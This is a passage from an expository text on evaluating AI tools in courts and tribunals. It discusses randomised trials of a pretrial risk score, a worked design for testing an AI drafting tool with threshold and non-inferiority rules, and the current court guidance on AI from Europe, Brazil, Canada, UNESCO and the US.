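Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. These are the judge's decisions with and without the PSA:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The researchers could compute the PSA's recommendation even when the judge did not see it. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation somewhat more often when they saw it, but they required cash bail at almost the same rate either way. When the judge's decision and the PSA's recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

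The advice made no statistically significant difference to the judge's error rate, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The same was true when they looked separately at men, women, white people and people who were not white. A trial of this size could have missed a change of a few percentage points, so the result does not prove that the PSA had no effect. But an institution that had measured only agreement between the judge and the tool would have recorded a rise of almost six points and might have mistaken it for greater accuracy.

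Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had followed the PSA in every case. No case in the trial was decided by the PSA alone, and when it recommended release but the judge required bail, nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have required cash bail from substantially more people who did not need it. A large language model that took the judge's place also made less accurate decisions, but that result is from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

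In this trial, a correct decision means only a correct prediction, which is a narrower standard than a good bail decision. If the judge requires cash bail from a person who would miss court with or without it, the method counts the decision as correct, even though the bail did not get the person to court. As with asylum claims, a reasonable decision can also turn out badly by chance. In a large trial, luck should affect both groups equally, so it is less of a problem for comparing groups than for judging individual decisions.

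*Triage Score* (2026) extends this research with a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah. It develops a way to compare a judge alone, a judge with the score and the score alone. Its researchers could see all the information that judges had when they decided. It also points out that a person may stay in jail after a judge requires no bail, for instance because the arrest broke the terms of release in another case. Researchers who treated everyone in that group as free would count some people as reliable when they had no chance to miss court.

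### Other evidence on risk scores

Risk scores can be informative without improving a judge's decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how well the scores predict, how they compare with judges, and what happens when judges receive them as advice.

Researchers often measure how well a risk score predicts by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to miss court or offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. One earlier review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.70, the score puts the two people in the wrong order three times in ten.

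More sophisticated algorithms might do better. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained one on past bail cases and found that judges released people with a predicted 75% risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. To deal with selective labels, they used the random assignment of cases to judges, since a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would detain. In their simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime (measured mainly by missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

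Those are estimates of what a court could achieve by following the algorithm. Judges who receive a score as advice often reject it, and some have good reasons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that a minority outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had other aggravating features. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, although that predicted little. To benefit from overrides, a court would need to know which judges make them well.

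Overrides can also introduce unfairness. In Virginia, where judges receive a risk score at sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the recommendation based on it in favour of some defendants, and gave Black defendants longer sentences than the score alone would explain. The scores' influence on sentences weakened over time, so a trial that ended after a few months might have overstated their lasting effect.

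Observational studies make risk scores look more useful than the Dane County trial does. A meta-analysis of 22 of them by Viljoen and colleagues found that where courts used risk tools, people had 37% lower odds of being locked up and 15% lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a score as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, so the differences found in a simple comparison may reflect the whole reform rather than the score alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

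They also take the frequent overrides as reassurance that judges do not defer blindly to machines. That inference is reasonable for risk scores but may not hold for tools like JudgeGPT. A judge who disagrees with a score can ignore it and write the same order they would have written without it. Rejecting an AI draft means writing a new one, which is harder for a judge with hundreds of cases waiting. Mehmood and colleagues logged what judges asked JudgeGPT to do but did not report how often the judges rejected its drafts.

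## Designing an evaluation in which speed cannot make up for lower quality

A hypothetical tribunal decides 12,000 disability benefit claims a year and is considering an AI tool that drafts its decisions. Its 30 adjudicators spend an average of three hours on each claim, and a higher body reverses 3% of all their decisions. Another 6,000 claims are waiting, so a new claimant waits about six months.

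Suppose the tribunal uses the tool for a random half of one year's claims. Once the appeals have finished, it has these results:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Average time per claim | 3 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Reversals, as a share of all decisions | 3% | 4% |
| Second adjudicator reached a different result | 15% | 16% |
| Average fairness rating from claimants who lost, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

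The second adjudicators decided a sample of the claims again, alone and without the tool. If the tribunal used the tool for every claim, it would save 9,000 hours a year, and the higher body would reverse 120 more decisions.

### Two scoring rules

A manager could combine these results in a weighted sum. Say the tool earns one point for each 1% of time saved and one for each rise of 0.1 in the fairness rating. It loses ten points for each percentage point added to reversals and two for each percentage point added to disagreement. Its score is

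25 − (10 × 1) − (2 × 1) + 1 = 14.

The score is positive, so the manager adopts the tool. With the other results unchanged, the score would have stayed positive until reversals reached 5.4% of decisions, or 288 more a year than before. A tool that halved the time per claim could have raised reversals to almost 8% before its score turned negative. Under this rule, a faster tool can cause more errors and still be adopted.

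Under a threshold rule, time saved counts only if the tool passes every quality measure. Before the trial starts, the tribunal sets the largest loss it will accept on each measure. The tool passes a measure only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss is below that limit.

| Quality measure | Largest acceptable loss | Measured loss (95% confidence interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
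| Reversals | 1 point | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | Fail |
| Disagreement with second adjudicator | 5 points | 1.0 (−2.5 to 4.5) | Pass |
| Fairness rating | 0.2 | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) | Pass |

A negative loss is an improvement. The tool fails on reversals, so the tribunal rejects it in its present form, however much time it saves.

The threshold rule limits the loss of accuracy in advance, whereas a weighted sum permits more loss as the tool saves more time. Tripling the weight on reversals would make the tool's score negative (−6), but a tool that saved half the time with the same errors would still score 19. A manager could also choose the weights after seeing the results to get the verdict they want. Defenders of weighted sums can correctly reply that every institution trades accuracy for speed, since a judge could always hear one more witness. The threshold rule also permits some loss, and it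 gives opposite verdicts on two tools that fall just either side of a limit.

ACUS warns of a similar problem in ordinary quality reviews, where too much emphasis on timeliness can hide inaccurate decisions.

### Non-inferiority tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that the tool makes no difference and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. A small trial may not produce such evidence even if the tool does harm. Suppose a pilot covers 300 claims in each group, and the higher body reverses 9 decisions made without the tool (3%) and 15 made with it (5%). The p-value is about 0.2, so the tribunal could truthfully report no significant difference. But the confidence interval for the change in the reversal rate runs from a fall of 1.1 percentage points to a rise of 5.1, which would mean about 600 more reversals a year.

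A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the tool is worse by at least a margin fixed in advance, and requires evidence against that. If d is the measured rise in the reversal rate, the tool passes when

d + 1.96 × standard error < margin.

The pilot fails this test because 5.1 is well above the one-point margin. In the full trial of 6,000 claims per group, a tool with 192 reversals, against 180 in the other group, would pass. The measured rise would be 0.2 points, and the interval would run from −0.4 to 0.8, which stays below the margin.

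Choosing the margin is a moral judgment, because a margin of one point would allow up to 120 more reversals a year. The tribunal should consult claimants' representatives about the margin and publish it before anyone sees the results.

Carelessness in running a trial makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If adjudicators secretly use a public chatbot for half of their "unassisted" claims, and the chatbot does as much harm as the official tool, a true one-point rise in the error rate will look like half a point. This is a real risk, since many control-group judges in Pakistan's JudgeGPT trial reported using generative AI.

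If the tribunal compares each new version of the tool only with the previous one, small declines in quality can add up. Three versions that each add half a percentage point to the reversal rate could raise it from 3% to 4.5% without any of them exceeding the margin. To prevent this, the tribunal should permanently decide a small share of claims, perhaps 10%, without the tool and compare each new version with those.

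### How many claims the trial needs

The usual approximate formula for comparing two rates is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where n is the number of decisions in each group, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a rise in reversals from 3% to 4% of decisions,

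n = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0384) / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300.

The two groups together need about 10,600 decisions, or almost 11 months of the tribunal's work.

For a non-inferiority test with a margin of one percentage point, the planner assumes that both rates are truly 3% and divides by the square of the margin in the sample-size formula. This gives about 4,600 decisions in each group. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number to over 18,000, which would take the tribunal three years.

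Under the threshold rule, a good tool can also fail by chance. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a tool that does no harm, the tool will pass all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Raising the combined chance to 80% requires samples about 50% larger. A tribunal that cannot collect samples that large should choose fewer measures.

The tribunal should randomise claims rather than adjudicators. If it gave the tool to 15 adjudicators and withheld it from the other 15, it would have to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to allow for differences between adjudicators, where m is the number of claims per adjudicator and ρ is the correlation between results from the same adjudicator. With 400 claims each and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial would need about five times as many claims. Having every adjudicator decide some claims with the tool and others without it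 avoids most of this increase, although habits learned from the tool may affect the unassisted decisions.

### A job and a time for each measure

| When | Measure | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| First eight weeks | Blind comparison of decisions on 200 closed claims | Whether to try the tool on live claims |
| During the trial year | Claims decided twice, and results that changed after the adjudicator saw the draft | Whether to continue, restrict or stop |
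| Within months of each decision | Survey of claimants | Whether the tool affects how adjudicators treat people |
| Two to three years after the start | Reversals, and appeals conceded before a hearing | Final verdict |

In the blind comparison, one adjudicator decides each closed claim with the tool, another decides it without, and experts choose the better decision. Suppose the tribunal requires evidence that the assisted version wins at least 40% of the time. If the experts have no preference, 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of passing. The tribunal can also plant faults in some drafts and count how many adjudicators notice. It should repeat this stage for every major upgrade.

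In the live trial, adjudicators read the file and record a provisional result with one main reason before the tool shows its draft. Adjudicators working without the tool also record a provisional result, so that both groups follow the same steps.

Suppose adjudicators change their result after seeing the draft in 240 of the 6,000 assisted claims. Three senior adjudicators then read only those 240 files, without knowing which result came first. If they prefer the later result in 150 claims and the earlier one in 90, the changes produced a net gain of 60 by their standard. If the numbers are reversed, the changes did harm. The panel also needs to read the changed results from the unassisted group, because people sometimes change their minds while writing their reasons.

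Recording a provisional result may itself protect adjudicators from anchoring, so the trial's findings may no longer apply if the tribunal later drops this step.

For the claims decided twice, the second adjudicator works without the tool, because two people who share a tool may agree by repeating its errors. The two adjudicators also do not confer. If assisted decisions differ from these second opinions more often than unassisted decisions do, the tool is probably changing results. Those changes may be improvements, so the panel also reads the disagreements. With 800 claims in each group and a normal disagreement rate of 15%, a tool that adds no disagreement has an 80% chance of passing a test with a five-point margin.

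Adjudicators will not use the tool every time. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's body on court efficiency, states that judges should be free to decline AI suggestions without having to justify doing so. The evaluator should therefore compare all the claims assigned to the tool group with all those assigned to the other group, whether or not the adjudicator used the tool. If adjudicators decline it mainly for difficult claims, a comparison based on actual use would make the tool look better than it is.

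### Hard cases and groups of claimants

An average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a different tool leaves the tribunal's overall reversal rate at exactly 3%:

| | Claims a year | Reversals without the tool | Reversals with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 9,600 | 168 (1.75%) | 120 (1.25%) |
| Hard claims | 2,400 | 192 (8%) | 240 (10%) |
| All claims | 12,000 | 360 (3%) | 360 (3%) |

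The tribunal should define hard claims by what is in the file when the claim arrives, such as conflicting medical reports. If it defined them by how long they took to decide, the tool could change which claims counted as hard.

AI may affect easy and hard claims differently. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues saw signs of faster work mainly on claims that already took only two to five minutes.

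The tribunal cannot quickly detect the harm to hard claims from reversals, because detecting a rise in the reversal rate from 8% to 10% takes about 3,200 claims in each group and the trial year provides only 1,200. It can get an earlier warning by drawing half of its sample of twice-decided claims from hard claims, then weighting the results to match the full caseload, though this makes the overall figure somewhat less precise.

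The tribunal should also report results separately for groups of claimants, such as those who need an interpreter or have no representative. Magesh and colleagues made sure their sample of claims reflected claimants' race, ethnicity, gender and preferred language. But small groups produce false alarms. With ten groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A poor result for one group should prompt the evaluator to read that group's files and collect more data, rather than trigger an automatic rejection.

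If the tool fails only on hard claims, the tribunal can limit its use to ordinary ones. This would keep 80% of the time saved, or 7,200 hours a year, assuming the tool saves as much time on an ordinary claim as on a hard one.

### Delay as an injustice

The most serious objection to a threshold rule is that waiting hurts people too. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time". Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for their disability appeals, and about 7% died while waiting. During the pandemic, the share of American unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. Someone who can't pay the rent may think a tribunal has the wrong priorities if it rejects a faster tool because of a one-percentage-point difference in reversals.

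The invented tribunal can estimate how much claimants would gain from faster decisions. If it used the tool for every claim, it could decide 16,000 claims a year in its 36,000 working hours, instead of 12,000. With 12,000 new claims arriving, the backlog would fall from 6,000 to 2,000 in a year, and new claimants would wait an average of three months instead of six. If half of these new claimants are entitled to benefits, that half would wait a combined 18,000 fewer months for money they are owed.

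The tool also adds 120 reversals. If each corrects a wrongful refusal after 14 months, the delays total 1,680 months, far less than the gain. But some people who are wrongly refused never appeal. If each loses five years of benefits, 272 of these unappealed errors would cancel the rest of the gain. That is just over two for each extra reversal. This is quite possible, because most people who lose a benefits claim do not appeal. The panel that reads changed results has the best chance of finding these errors.

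Adding up months also does not show who bears the loss. If twenty people each receive their money three months earlier and another person wrongly loses five years of it, the total is zero, but the gains to the twenty do not compensate the person who lost the money.

It would be better to treat delay as a quality measure with its own threshold. The tribunal could require evidence that the tool will cut the average wait by at least a month. It should measure the wait rather than staff hours, because managers could use the saved hours for something else. A shorter wait would be a condition of adoption, but it could not make up for a failure on reversals. Assisted and unassisted claims wait in the same queue, so the tribunal would have to estimate the effect on the wait from the time saved per claim, as above, and check the estimate after adoption.

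A tribunal in an emergency might reasonably accept a wider margin on reversals. It should announce the margin and an end date before the trial, so that nobody can widen the margin later so that a disappointing tool passes.

### Who runs the evaluation and what it costs

The vendor and the managers who bought the tool have an interest in its success, so neither should judge the results. A university or public audit office could assign the claims, hold the data and publish the analysis, while the tribunal supplies people who know the law. The US National Center for State Courts advises legal professionals who don't understand how a tool works to rely on an empirical evaluation of its risks from an independent, trusted source. ACUS also recommends giving reviewers enough time to do the job well and considering whether to release case data, without names, to outside researchers.

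Outside control of an evaluation also carries risks, since a government that dislikes a tribunal's rulings could use the evaluation to pressure the tribunal. The International Consortium for Court Excellence's *Global Measures of Court Performance* (2020) describes performance measures as instruments of power and urges courts to take ownership of them. Letting the tribunal set the margins and an outside body calculate the results would limit the risks of both outside and internal control.

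Nobody should use the scores to rate individual adjudicators. Doing so would encourage adjudicators to aim for high scores rather than good decisions, as Goodhart's law predicts. It could also make their provisional results less honest, and the design depends on those. An adjudicator who expected a penalty for changing her mind could record a vague first view, or stick to a wrong one. The evaluator needs to know who decided each claim to compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool, but can replace names with codes and keep the key from managers.

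The work might take this many hours:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Deciding 200 closed claims twice and comparing the results | 1,150 |
| Recording 12,000 provisional results, at five minutes each | 1,000 |
| Deciding 1,600 live claims a second time, at 90 minutes each | 2,400 |
| Three people reading about 600 disputed files, at an hour each | 1,800 |
| Survey and analysis | 650 |
| Total | 7,000 |

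The evaluation would take 7,000 hours, or 19% of the adjudicators' working year, though outside staff could do some of the work. The tool would save about 4,500 hours on the assisted half of the claims, leaving a net loss of about 2,500 hours, enough time to decide more than 800 claims. If the tool passes, full use would save 7,000 hours in under ten months. A smaller tribunal could share the work of evaluation with others that use the same tool.

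This is a serious burden for a real agency. Magesh and colleagues report that their trial strained Colorado's labour department, whose backlog limited how many adjudicators it could spare. But a poor system can do much more harm. They cite a model that Michigan deployed in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud, which led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants and fines of up to $100,000 for some of them.

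### What existing frameworks ask courts to measure

The International Framework for Court Excellence is a voluntary guide that courts use to assess themselves. According to the Federal Judicial Center, it covers fairness, impartiality, independence, integrity, accessibility and timeliness. The International Consortium for Court Excellence turned such values into eleven measures:

- user satisfaction
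- access fees
- clearance rate
- cases finished on time
- length of pretrial custody
- integrity of court files
- backlog
- certainty of trial dates
- employee engagement
- compliance with court orders
- cost per case.

None of the eleven scores measures reversals or whether decisions are correct. User satisfaction includes whether people believe the court is accurate, and file integrity concerns the accuracy of records. If the invented tribunal adopted its tool, its scores for clearance, timeliness, backlog and cost could improve, and the 120 extra reversals would not directly lower any score.

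The Consortium wants measures that managers can act on quickly, ideally in real time. That is sensible for spotting a growing backlog, but it excludes the results of most appeals, which can take months or years to arrive. A court that follows this advice when it adopts AI will learn about speed long before it learns about errors.

Newer guidance on AI focuses more on decisions. CEPEJ's guidelines recommend adopting generative AI in phases. Courts should start with administrative tasks and measure workload, user satisfaction and the time staff need to adapt. When they move on to drafting support, they should check decisions for bias and run A/B tests, which compare work with and without the tool. More advanced uses require a positive evaluation of the earlier phases and a plan for going back.

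The CEPEJ guidelines come close to a threshold rule, because they state that AI should not weaken procedural safeguards and that courts should be able to return to their old systems if AI brings no objective improvement. But the A/B tests are for "efficiency comparison", and the required improvements are in response time, clarity, consistency and case management, not accuracy. The guidelines also call for rigorous evaluation of the AI's accuracy, but don't explain how to test whether judges who use it reach better results.

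One of its suggested indicators compares performance with "pre-AI systems", the kind of historical comparison that made the Colorado tool look better than it was. It also recommends pilots in small, standardised disputes with only documentary evidence. Such pilots limit the harm a tool can do, but a tool that passes them may still fail on hard cases.

UNESCO issued guidelines for the use of AI in courts in December 2025. Fortune (2024) reported that the 2024 draft called for outside audits that developers would have to cooperate with, and for courts to keep publishing impact evaluations and performance reports. According to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, the final version covers AI from procurement to "ongoing evaluation" and serves as a reference for national rules, not a single model. Digital Watch's launch notice, *UNESCO launches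 AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, illustrates the benefits of AI with a rise of nearly 300% in case processing in Argentina, a figure that measures only throughput.

Brazil's binding *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), issued by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), requires courts to monitor AI tools continuously and audit high-risk ones regularly. Periodic reports must assess how the tools affect fair, impartial and efficient judging. If a court finds discriminatory bias, it must take corrective measures, which can include suspending the tool, and it must abandon a tool whose bias it can't remove. These duties could support a threshold rule, but the resolution's article on reports does not specify how to measure fair judging. A court could therefore report only processing times and a bias check, without learning whether its decisions had become less accurate.

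Canadian and American guidance leaves courts more choice. In its new guidelines, the Canadian Judicial Council asks courts to be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved their AI systems (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). In *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025), NCSC asks American state courts to monitor AI outputs for bias and evaluate the effects on different communities. The New York State Unified Court System (2026) has a committee monitoring feedback from more than 200 judges and staff who piloted Microsoft's Copilot. Such feedback can reveal practical problems, but users may like a tool that brings no measurable gain in speed or quality, as Colorado's examiners did.

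Courts have collected little of the evidence these documents call for. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) lists 176 digital and AI tools, mostly in Europe, but finds that countries have no systematic way to collect data on the effects of AI. It also finds no evidence yet that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. Accuracy was higher with AI in the Los Angeles experiment on default judgments, but the participants were law students checking mostly factual requirements, not judges deciding live cases.

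From December 2027, the main duties of the EU's AI Act will apply to high-risk systems, which include tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act requires the system itself to be appropriately accurate, and it requires some institutions to assess the risks to fundamental rights before they use it. A court could meet both requirements without comparing its judges' decisions with and without the tool.
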